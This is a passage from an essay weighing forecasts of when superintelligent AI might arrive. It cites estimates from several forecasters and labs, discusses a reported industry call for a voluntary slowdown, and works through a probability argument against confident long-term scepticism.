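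Other forecasters who take rapid progress seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and says he thinks some people are overreacting. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a little under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, roughly double an earlier estimate.

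In March 2025, Anthropic expected systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. That date is now close, and while Claude arguably meets the standard in mathematics, it does not yet meet it in most disciplines.

### Which odds are defensible

Someone who thinks superintelligence is very unlikely before 2028 can reasonably cite Naam's figures and the models' poor results on tasks that need judgement. Estimates of 5% and 40% are both consistent with the measurements. People who give these estimates disagree about how far success at checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks, and nobody has measured that well enough to settle it. For the same reason, the evidence doesn't support near-certainty that superintelligence will arrive by 2030.

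Politics adds to the uncertainty. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown. A real slowdown would make superintelligence less likely in the next few years without making it harder to build, so forecasters should specify whether they allow for one.

The view that superintelligence is very unlikely this century is much harder to defend. If the chance of it appearing were 1% a year from 2027 to 2100, the total chance over that period would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁴, or about 52%. To keep the total below 5%, the yearly chance would have to be under 0.07%.

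This calculation treats the years as independent, which is the same mistake as multiplying dependent premises, since an undiscovered barrier would prevent superintelligence in every year. But if such a barrier has a 50% chance of existing, and the yearly chance is otherwise 1%, the total chance is still 26%. To get below 5%, a sceptic who accepted that yearly figure would have to be more than 90% sure that the barrier exists. A general distrust of extraordinary claims cannot justify that much confidence, so the sceptic would need a good argument for a particular barrier.
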